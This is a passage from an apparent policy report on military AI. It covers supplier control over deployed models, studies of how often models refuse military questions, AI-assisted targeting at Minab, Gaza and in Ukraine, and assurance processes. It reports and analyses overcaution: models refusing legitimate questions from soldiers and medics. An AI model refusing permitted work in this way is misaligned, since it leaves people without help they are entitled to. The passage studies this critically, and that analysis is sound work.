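The most important sentence for suppliers comes right after the assurance of lawful operation. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that "no commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The stated reason is to protect American troops. The requirement covers unhappy suppliers as well as foreign enemies, and either would put a crew in the same danger by stopping its software during a battle.

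The rule concerns what a supplier is able to do, so the supplier must not have a kill switch, and a promise never to use one would not be enough. On the most natural reading, a company may change the model if the government knows and agrees, but it may not keep the power to shut the model down, even with the government's approval.

Whether the ban covers a refusal depends on how the refusal came about. Suppose a company delivers a model that refuses to help plan attacks on hospitals, tells the department so, and the department accepts it. Nobody has altered the system without approval. If a routine update later adds a refusal to discuss drone strikes and the company doesn't mention it, that looks like a material modification. Refusals that arise as unintended side effects of training are harder to classify. For example, an update meant to stop the model from helping the public build bombs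 might also make it refuse questions from a bomb disposal team, even though nobody at the company decided that it should. The department would need to test each update for new refusals as well as new errors.

Agencies must end the contracts and subcontracts of companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year for needs such as operations and testing. A supplier that objects to a use therefore has a strong reason to raise its objections before signing. Raising them then is useful if the department listens, but the lawful-use clause leaves little to negotiate.

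### How often models refuse military questions

Several research teams have measured refusals, and their results range from almost none to almost all, because they asked very different questions.

*From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested whether eight models would help break the law of war, for example by advising on attacks against civilians. At the other extreme, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on multiple-choice questions about US military rules, with violent wording removed. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on recommending a course of action in scenarios based on real wars since 1945. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on realistic questions, written by US Army veterans, that a model might classify as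 unsafe.

| Study | What the models faced | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mavi and colleagues | 322 requests to violate the law of war | Over 90% for most models, over 98% for the best |
| FitzGerald and colleagues | 221 legitimate questions, chosen because models were likely to refuse them | 25.8% to 98.2% |
| Li and colleagues | 136 scenarios from real wars | 0.7% to 18.4% |
| Johns and colleagues | 519 questions about military rules | 0% to 1.7% |

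(The figures for Mavi and colleagues come from *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which calls these refusals encouraging but fragile, since they might not hold up in long conversations or when a user tries to get around them.)

FitzGerald and colleagues, who work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models, selected questions that models tend to refuse. A refusal rate of 98 percent on their list therefore doesn't mean that a model refuses 98 percent of what soldiers ask. The results do show that public models can refuse many questions that experienced soldiers consider legitimate, and that refusal rates differ widely between models. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 refused 95.2 percent of the questions, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1 percent and gave vague answers to another 12.8 percent. A company's position on contracts is therefore a poor guide to how often its public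 model refuses, and the versions it supplies to the military may behave differently.

A high refusal rate is also weak evidence that a model knows the law. In the scenarios from real wars, GPT-5.4 Pro refused most often, at 18.4 percent, and 88.5 percent of its decisions complied with the law of war. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 percent, and 92 percent of its decisions complied. The commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, even though those scenarios involved similar levels of violence. The models seem to have reacted more to the sensitivity of the topic than to the lawfulness of the action.

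Li and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that refusals are "completely decoupled" from compliance. Across their nine models, the two have a correlation of about 0.7, because the three smallest models refused almost nothing and complied less than 40 percent of the time. The correlation may only mean that large companies train their models more thoroughly in every respect. But it is still a reason not to judge a military model by how rarely it refuses, since the small models that approved strikes on hospitals would rank near the top.

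### When a refusal is a fault

Johns and colleagues are right to count any refusal of their questions as a failure. One question is what rule limits an attack that is likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is the proportionality rule and the duty to take feasible precautions. A model that refuses because the question mentions civilian deaths withholds information that could protect civilians. A medic who asks how to treat nerve gas poisoning also needs an answer at once. Refusals like these hinder the mission and can add to the harm.

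A refusal is a safeguard if the request is unlawful and the model would otherwise give the user real help with it. A model should refuse to help an officer who asks when a market is most crowded in order to kill as many shoppers as possible. The refusal blocks what the officer wants, but it prevents harm and serves the military as an institution, which forbids the attack.

Unlawful requests are probably rare, which creates the same problem that false alarms caused for the truck software. Suppose soldiers send a model 100,000 requests, of which 100 are clearly unlawful, and it refuses 98 of those along with 2 percent of the lawful ones. That makes 1,998 wrong refusals, so fewer than 5 percent of its refusals are right. Soldiers would soon learn to treat a refusal as a glitch. If the model wrongly refused only 1 lawful request in 1,000, about half of its refusals would be right, and an officer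 might stop to consider whether a given refusal was justified.

Whether to refuse a doubtful request depends on the costs of each mistake. Let q be the probability that a request is unlawful, U the harm from helping with an unlawful one, and C the cost of refusing a lawful one. Refusing is better on balance when

q > C/(C + U)

If helping with an unlawful request (U) is 99 times as bad as refusing a lawful one (C), the model should refuse when the probability that the request is unlawful exceeds 1 percent. But C varies with the situation. A staff officer drafting a plan for next month would lose a few minutes to a wrong refusal and have to call a lawyer, whereas wrongly refusing a crew under fire might lead to deaths. A single refusal policy can't suit both, which supports the department's view that the people who know the mission should set the rules. However, a military that gives little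 weight to foreign civilians will set U too low, which is a reason for some outside limit.

Models also have only the information the user gives them. The commander who wants to destroy the refugees' trucks could ask for "a plan to interdict vehicle traffic on this road after dark". The request is ordinary, and without information about who travels on the road, a model has no reason to refuse. Refusals mainly stop people who openly state an unlawful purpose, and the prompts that produced high refusal rates in the study by Mavi and colleagues stated one. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) instead tests models against legal targeting rules and a US military measure of acceptable civilian casualties. This kind of test can identify a model that never refuses a lawful question but regularly recommends bad targets.

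Instead of simply answering or refusing, a model could answer and point out that the plan doesn't identify who uses the road. It could also send the request to a military lawyer or keep a record for later review. Johns and colleagues suggest a separate program that checks a model's output against military rules and passes doubtful cases to a person. A warning that arrives with the answer would barely delay the crew under fire, but it is a weaker safeguard than a refusal because the commander in the refugee case can ignore it.

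### The soldier's duty to refuse

Soldiers face a similar question, and the law gives them fairly little room to refuse orders. US military law presumes that an order is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys one takes the risk of being wrong. The presumption does not cover a plainly illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Under the Law of War Manual, members of the armed forces must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. The standard example is an order to fire on shipwrecked sailors. Following an order is no defense if the soldier knew it was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense would have known.

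In terms of the formula, the law sets a high threshold for q, so a soldier needs much more than a 1 percent suspicion to refuse an order. One reason is that C is large for an army as a whole, since units that argued over every order would lose battles. Another is that a soldier's refusal is not the only protection, because lawyers advise on the order and the commander who gives it can go to prison.

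A soldier's duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders doesn't extend to orders that are lawful but unwise, so it supports less than Anthropic asked for. Anthropic's two limits covered uses that might be lawful, including surveillance that it thought should be illegal but might not be. The closer comparison is with a civilian who declines a job at an arms factory. People may decline such a job for any reason, but they can't then decide how the army uses the weapons.

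But the soldier's duty also supports requiring models to refuse clearly unlawful orders, which the department has not publicly done in either the January strategy or the memorandum. Such refusals would be consistent with a contract for "any lawful use", which gives the military no right to unlawful uses, and with the memorandum's requirement that AI operate within the law. If a model takes over a drone operator's job, nobody will have the duty to refuse the order against the refugees unless the department makes refusal a requirement.

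Even then, a model would not fully substitute for the operator. A soldier on the scene may see children in the trucks, and can be punished for firing anyway. Soldiers also differ, so an order that ten of them accept may trouble the eleventh, whereas copies of one model will tend to respond to it in the same way. If the model fails to recognise an unlawful order, it fails in every unit that uses it. If an update makes it refuse a lawful order, commanders in all those units lose its help at once.

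## What has the use of AI in recent wars shown?

Anthropic and the Department of Defense argued mostly about what Claude might do in future wars. Armed forces have already used other AI in recent wars, mainly software that helps people choose targets and software that steers a drone in its last seconds of flight. They and their suppliers have given figures for how fast these systems work, how many people use them and how often the drones hit their targets, but they have published very little about harm to civilians.

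### Maven in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior US officials said the military relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Project Maven began with video software, but this system, built by the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff can also use it to plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

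The reported signs of success all concern volume. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's retelling of a Bloomberg investigation. Its headline is stronger than its text. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), an opinion piece that cites Reuters. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September a Pentagon official put the number of Maven's users above 100,000.

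The department's January strategy tells officials to measure usage and speed. Neither shows how many targets were correctly identified. A list of 1,000 targets that is 99.9 percent correct still contains one mistake.

### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 156 to at least 175. The lower figure comes from a local prosecutor quoted in Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026), and the higher one from an early report by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

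The missiles seem to have worked as designed. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that accurate guided munitions hit the site, rather than weapons whose guidance had failed. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the UN mission also rejected the idea that an attack on the military facility next door had hit the school by accident. Whatever went wrong happened when somebody chose the target, so the strike would have passed a test of the missiles' accuracy.

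The school stood on land that had once been inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents that the school also had a website. But people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that US military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to Erfan, an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. An early US assessment described in CBS News' *Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike* had also raised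 the possibility that the intelligence was out of date.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | The UN mission's findings; the head of US Central Command said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with one (Shalev) | President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame |
| US records still listed the site as military | Bloomberg's sources and the early US assessment | The Pentagon has published no findings |
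| Maven recommended the site as a target | Bloomberg's sources | The Pentagon has declined to comment |
| Maven malfunctioned | None published | Palantir denies that any evidence shows its software was at fault |
| Software ordered the attack | None published | The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision (EconoTimes) |

Reports that AI played a role in the US strike on the Minab school rely on anonymous accounts of an unpublished review, and that role has not been officially established. Claude's role is even less certain. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that planners did not necessarily use Maven's Claude-based tools for the attack.

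The anonymous accounts disagree less than their headlines suggest. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people and outdated information. In September, Bloomberg's sources also blamed outdated information, and added that some staff at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Some had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

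If that is right, the staff trusted Maven to have a property that nobody had assured. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data", which describes what the product was supposed to do. After the strike, the company added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags errors that human reviewers missed. The earlier version could have met every requirement without that function, much as the strike cell's software in the truck example reliably marked the refugees' trucks.

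Stale records misdirected bombs long before modern AI. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because US databases still had the embassy at its old address. What Maven may have changed is how long people had to notice such a mistake. Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Erfan, and no civilian harm specialist assessed the school site before the strike. One person working around the clock could give each of 1,000 targets less than a minute and a half. Ten people could give each about 14 minutes. (Planners must have chosen many of the first day's targets earlier, so this is only a rough guide to the pressure.)

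The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though news accounts differ on which crime it named. Hegseth said in March that the United States never targets civilians. Both statements could be sincere, because someone can deliberately target a building while believing it is a naval office. According to the Asser Institute's analysis, that belief is a weak defense because the failure to take precautions was so apparent that planners could hardly deny having at least accepted the risk.

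The Pentagon has been slow to give its own account of the Iran school strike. It delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold them until after the midterm elections. The elections have passed, and the Pentagon appears not to have released the findings.

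### The September hearing

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Experiments on supervision have found one reason, overconfidence, and Minab suggests another, which is that a reviewer who consults the same database as the software will find the same mistake there. Semafor pointed out in March that reviewers had little reason to doubt that the site was military without comparing current satellite photographs with older ones.

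If one site record in 1,000 is out of date, a reviewer who only rereads the records will approve all the outdated ones. A reviewer who checks each site against a recent image and spots nine in ten of the changes will cut the errors to one in 10,000. Both reviews count as human approval, but only the second adds new information, and it takes time that a faster process tends to remove.

Rules written for autonomous weapons would not have helped, because there was a person between the software and the missile. The definition used in the UN talks also leaves out Maven, because it requires a single system to both select and strike a target, according to reporting by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

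### Israel's target lists in Gaza

The best-known account of AI in the Gaza war is journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 about a system called Lavender. It relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who described Lavender as software that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack, and a third alerted officers when a man marked as a target came home.

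The public measure of success was again the number of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that analysts had once produced 50 targets in Gaza in a year, whereas an AI system produced 100 in a day.

Abraham's sources also gave an error rate, which is rare. They said that officers checked a sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked, found about 90 percent of the marks correct, and then received approval to use the list widely. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of them were not militants. The true number could be higher or lower because, according to the sources, the score needed to mark someone changed over time. A lower cut-off would bring in people with weaker links to armed groups.

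Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. Checking the target's sex could catch some mistaken identities but would miss a man who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Some of the disagreement may be over wording, because a database that ranks people could fit both descriptions. The 20-second review is harder to reconcile with the requirement for independent examination, unless officers ignored the rules. No outside body has had the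 records it would need to determine which account is correct.

Even a list with no errors would have left most of the danger to bystanders in place. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant. The military replied that it assesses proportionality for each strike. In a hypothetical case with a much lower toll per attack, a force bombs 100 men at home, 10 of whom were wrongly marked as militants, and each bomb also kills five relatives or neighbours. The attacks kill 510 people who were not militants. Correcting the list would cancel ten attacks and reduce that number to 450. The remaining deaths result from the decision to bomb homes and the number of deaths that commanders accept, which a test of the software's accuracy would not measure.

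Gaza's health ministry had counted about 33,000 deaths by the time the article appeared. The count doesn't separate fighters from civilians or identify deaths from attacks that began with an AI recommendation, so it can't be used to measure Lavender's effect.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

Ukraine uses AI to guide drones to targets that pilots have already picked, even if jamming cuts the radio link. In a 2025 report on Ukraine's AI-enabled warfare for the think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A unit might then need one or two drones for a target that used to take eight or nine.

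A commander would welcome that improvement, and it comes much closer to measuring mission completion than the number of Maven users. But like other measures of a weapon's accuracy, it doesn't account for whether the target was the right one. Pilots might, for example, choose 1,000 vehicles as targets, of which 20 are civilian.

| | 15% of drones hit | 75% of drones hit |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles hit | 147 | 735 |
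| Civilian vehicles hit | 3 | 15 |
| Civilian share of hits | 2% | 2% |

Better guidance increases correct and mistaken attacks by the same factor. If the unit stopped after hitting 147 military vehicles, it would hit three civilian vehicles with either kind of drone, but it would use 200 of the better drones instead of 1,000. The effect on civilians therefore depends on whether commanders use the improvement to launch fewer drones or to destroy more vehicles. Better guidance could also reduce harm that the table leaves out, because a drone without it may crash into something nobody targeted if it loses its link.

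UN human rights monitors recorded at least 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones in Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2025. Most of these casualties occurred in territory Ukraine controlled, which suggests that Russian drones caused them. The monitors did not separate drones with automated guidance from those that a person flew all the way to the target, so the hit rates and the casualty counts describe different sets of attacks.

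### The US program to reduce civilian harm

The Department of Defense did set up a program that could have collected better data. In August 2022, a year after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved an action plan on civilian harm. The plan created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and added specialists at military commands. It also called for a common system for managing data on civilian harm, and for steps against confirmation bias, which is reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. This plan led to the civilian harm wording in the system safety standard. In December 2023, the department made the program standing policy through an instruction, DoDI 3000.17, which gave duties to commanders, investigators and planners.

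*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. The Pentagon also scrapped its database of civilian harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. According to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg investigation, fewer than 20 people across the department still worked on reducing civilian harm, a cut of about 90 percent.

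Some of the program survives. Congress had written the centre into law, so a secretary can't simply abolish it. Wes Bryant, its former chief of harm assessments, told Turse that the department keeps it mainly so that it can say it obeys the law. Bryant was among those who lost their jobs, but the staffing figures are consistent with his view. The department also still reports civilian casualties to Congress each year. In its report on 2025, it accepted that two strikes in Yemen killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). However, Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, finds that the military has not accounted for dozens of other victims.

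There is no public evidence that the program's data reached the people who test AI. The operational test office issued its AI manual a year after the instruction, and the manual mentions neither civilians nor the law of war. Even the targeting staff seem to have lacked a reliable way to receive corrections, since in the Minab case the analyst's 2019 finding reportedly stayed in a separate system for seven years.

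Linking the work of investigators and testers would be useful and take fairly few resources. Investigators could give testers the files from past strikes that hit the wrong place, mixed with an equal number from correct strikes, with the outcomes removed. Testers could then count how many of the wrong targets Palantir's new checking function flags, and how many valid ones it flags by mistake. Scrapping the records makes this harder.

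### What a fair comparison would need

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, counted alleged US strikes there in the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, and the table adds deaths per strike.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
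|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Had deaths per strike stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. Faster targeting could explain the increase in strikes, which would fit the worry that militaries use gains in accuracy to carry out more attacks. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule that required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking officers could also approve strikes. Either change could have produced the same pattern without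 any AI. The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 might even be chance, since 1 in 7 of 64 strikes is only nine strikes.

Shabibi (2026) presents the Airwars research in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* and finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the figures, but they also contain no good evidence that Maven increased harm. Palantir maintains that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians but has not published figures that would show this.

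Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is unusually clear. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Judged only on detection, the software succeeded, because there was a vehicle there.

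People also make such mistakes without AI. Ramos, the Ranger veteran who argues for human judgment, authorised fire in Afghanistan in 2009 after radio intercepts, snipers and machine gunners all seemed to point to the enemy. His men wounded two fellow Rangers. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Neither this case nor the Belgrade embassy bombing can provide a human error rate to compare with Maven's.

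These cases can show how an attack goes wrong, and that speed, usage and hit rates can all look good while it does. They can't show whether AI raised or lowered civilian deaths overall, because nobody has published comparable figures for strikes planned without it. The comparison would need the following data:

- whether software proposed each target, and what other evidence supported it
- how long people reviewed the target, and whether they consulted an independent source
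- the type of target, the surroundings, the weapon and the rules in force at the time
- how many civilian deaths planners expected, and how many investigators later found, using the same methods for both kinds of strike
- the targets that people rejected and the attacks they called off

Such a comparison would also need many strikes. If civilians came to harm in 1 in 100 strikes planned without AI and 1 in 200 planned with it, analysts would need about 4,700 of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The Iran campaign was large enough, but if Maven supported almost all of its strikes, there is no group to compare them with. Earlier wars could supply one, but they involved different enemies, terrain and rules.

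The military could learn part of the answer without carrying out any strikes. Two teams, one with Maven and one without, could vet the same list of past targets at the pace of the first day in Iran. The list would consist of targets for which investigators have since established what was really there, and could include the school in Minab.

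## Can one assurance process cover both goals?

A comparison like that would show how many real targets Maven helped a team find and how many wrong targets the team approved. A military could judge these two results in one review or in separate reviews. A single review could center on an assurance case, a structured document that breaks a top claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each.

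### How an assurance case works

Suppose the top claim is that the vehicle-marking software finds at least 90 percent of the military vehicles in daylight video. A score of 95 percent on test images supports that claim only if smaller claims also hold. The test images must resemble the roads where crews will use the software, people must have labelled the images correctly, and the crews must have the version that testers examined. If every test image shows a desert and the crews are going to a forest, the gap is easy to see because no evidence supports the claim that the images resemble the roads.

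A good case also lists reasons why it might be wrong, which engineers call defeaters. For example, the enemy might cover its trucks with netting. The team then has to test the software on netted trucks or narrow the top claim to uncovered ones.

Someone still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports discussions about certifying AI in machinery, describes how hard it is to find objective criteria for accepting a case. Ideally, such criteria would lead any two auditors to the same verdict. Auditors would also need to know both safety engineering and data science, and few people do.

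### The Pentagon and MITRE framework

In April 2025, staff from the CDAO, the nonprofit MITRE and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory proposed a process for military AI based on assurance cases. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives every system the same top claim, which combines mission completion and harm avoidance: within its defined scope, the system will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable ..." throughout its life.

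The process has three phases. A program first describes the need, the system and its foreseeable misuse, breaks the top claim into smaller ones, and decides who will review the case. It then tests and improves the system until the reviewers accept the case. To keep the system assured after troops receive it, the program must continue to monitor it, investigate incidents and reassess it after major changes.

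Kapusta and colleagues prefer one process because separate offices can all approve a system and miss the same fault. In their example, security testers look for ordinary software flaws in a robot, and a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Neither group notices that a specially designed patch in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously. Separate reviews also make developers repeat tests and write several versions of the same report.

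The framework defines harm as any "undesirable impact to individuals, property, environment, society, or mission outcomes", and a mishap as any event that results in harm. Unlike the military's system safety standard, it doesn't limit mishaps to unintentional harm, so a family killed in a planned strike could count as a mishap if someone judges their deaths undesirable. But a failed mission also counts as harm, so a program could accept more danger to buses in order to miss fewer trucks and describe the result as a reduction in harm.

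The framework sets no acceptable level of risk and doesn't specify who must approve a system. Two programs could follow every step even if one accepted a wrong strike in every 100 and the other only one in 10,000. Kapusta and colleagues want the documents to give confidence to people "subjected to the system", a wider group than the Pentagon's usual list of warfighters, officials, taxpayers and allies. But each program chooses whose acceptance it needs, and is unlikely to ask villagers near a target.

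### A case with two top claims

A program could keep the single process but give it two top claims, so that success on one can't hide failure on the other. For the vehicle-marking software, the mission claim could again be that it marks at least 90 percent of the military vehicles in view, and the harm claim could be that fewer than one in 1,000 strikes relying on its marks hits a civilian vehicle.

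| Evidence | Use for the mission claim | Use for the harm claim |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images of military vehicles | Main evidence | Helps to estimate what share of marks are false |
| Labelled images of buses, tractors and ambulances | None | Shows how often the software marks them |
| A survey of traffic where crews will work | Shows whether the test images are realistic | Also gives the share of vehicles that are military |
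| Alerts when new video differs from the training data | Warn of missed targets | Warn of false marks |
| Attempts to fool the software | Attacks that hide trucks | Attacks that make buses look like trucks |
| Tests of whether crews reject false marks | None | Essential |

A calculation shows why the last row is essential. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, and the software marks 90 percent of those and one in 1,000 of the others. For every 1,000 vehicles, it would mark 18 correctly and about one falsely. If crews struck everything the software marked, about 5 percent of strikes would hit civilian vehicles, which is 50 times the limit. To meet the limit while still striking all the real targets the software marked, crews would have to reject more than 98 percent of the false marks.

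The harm claim therefore depends on the crews as much as on the software. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a similar point made in December 2025 by Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. He said wrong advice from AI does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, so protection has to focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard it.

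Splitting the harm claim also makes it easier to test. To be 95 percent confident of meeting the limit directly, testers would need about 3,000 strikes without hitting a civilian vehicle. They could instead run the software on about 3,000 images of civilian vehicles and show crews about 160 false marks, provided that neither the software nor the crews made a mistake in these tests. The false marks should be real mistakes by the software, because a tractor that looks like a truck to the software may also look like one to a tired analyst. But if testers are 95 percent confident in each result, they can be only about 90 percent confident that both hold.

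The strongest reason to keep both claims in one case is that they depend on the same settings. If developers let the software mark vehicles when it is less certain, it will find more trucks but also mark more buses. Two separate teams could each test the software at the setting that suits their claim and report success. A single case can require the software to pass both tests at the same setting.

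### When the mission can't wait

One process can therefore collect the evidence for both goals, but someone has to decide what happens when the system meets one but not the other. Suppose the software meets its mission claim, but tests show that three in every 1,000 strikes would hit a civilian vehicle. A commander wants to use the software immediately to find convoys supplying an attack on a friendly base.

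If harm is one factor in an overall judgment, officials weigh the benefit of stopping the convoys against the extra risk to civilians. In 200 strikes, they would expect the software's errors to cause 0.6 hits on civilian vehicles, compared with at most 0.2 if it met the limit. If stopping the convoys would probably save dozens of soldiers, they would approve the software, and that might be the right decision. But the crews may keep using it after the emergency, and over 10,000 strikes it would contribute to about 30 hits on civilian vehicles instead of at most 10. US operational testing is closest to this design, because the verdict takes safety results into account but doesn't depend on them alone.

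If harm is a fixed limit, any use of the software that exceeds it must be refused, however valuable the mission. The commander could still use the software to count vehicles, or for strikes that a second source confirms if tests show that this arrangement meets the limit. The refusal could lead to more deaths among soldiers. It could also lead to more civilian deaths if crews without the software hit civilian vehicles in five of every 1,000 strikes and carry out the same strikes anyway. Someone with enough authority can also change the limit, as happened with the limit on cluster munition duds.

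If an office outside the program must approve the system, the commander has to persuade people who aren't responsible for the program's schedule. The office could approve the software for 30 days on one road and require a second source for each strike. It needs enough experts to decide quickly, and it can lose them, as the Pentagon's operational test office did in 2025.

The last two designs work better together. A program could have a fixed harm limit, and only an outside office could grant short exceptions for urgent needs, so a program that missed the limit could not exempt itself. Each exception should have an end date, because otherwise the program would have little reason to fix the software.

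British officials discussed the same problem in May 2024, when they asked their advisers how to handle urgent purchases of AI. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024), panel members questioned whether to give up robustness and reliability for speed, and noted that some legal requirements can't change. They also suggested that better explanations from an AI system might make up for shorter testing. That seems doubtful when a crew has seconds to decide and may not have time to read an explanation.

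### The British directive

The UK Ministry of Defence has combined parts of all three designs in its directive on dependable AI, known as JSP 936. It applies to everything from software that recognises objects in surveillance video to language models that help with personnel work. Each use of AI gets a rating for ethical risk, based on how likely harm is and how serious it would be. There are five ratings, from Minor to Critical, and a higher rating sends the decision to more senior people:

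- Minor and Moderate risks stay with the service or agency that runs the project.
- Major risks go to committees that oversee the whole ministry.
- Critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers.

The rating covers the risk that remains when safeguards work as intended, so if a team overestimates a safeguard, the decision can go to someone too junior. If the team assumes that crews reject 98 percent of false marks, the vehicle-marking software looks close to safe. If crews reject only 60 percent, about 2 percent of strikes would hit civilian vehicles, roughly 20 times the limit.

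Every service and agency must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that suitable checks are in place and that someone is accountable for each system. The board of each service or agency must also send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence. Large or risky projects should have an ethics manager and some form of independent assurance. The ethics manager can also be the safety manager, if that person is competent and independent enough.

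The directive treats safety, ethics and law somewhat differently. For safety, teams must analyse the new hazards that AI brings and add them to the project's existing safety case. For ethics, the directive accepts that risks may sometimes require "trade-offs with operational effectiveness and military requirements", and the senior officer must ensure that these trade-offs are identified and managed. For law, the directive offers no similar trade-off, and teams must get advice at the start, find out which national and international rules apply, and comply with them.

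The directive also has a stopping rule. Teams must halt development or use if severe harm is happening, significant harm is imminent or the risk is catastrophic, and they can't resume until the risk is under control. But the directive sets no numerical limit on harm, so the commander's software, at three wrong strikes in 1,000, would not clearly trigger the rule until it was about to hit someone. Missing a harm target would probably raise the software's risk rating. Senior officials or ministers, who are outside the program but part of the government that wants the system, could then accept the risk.

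### How it has worked so far

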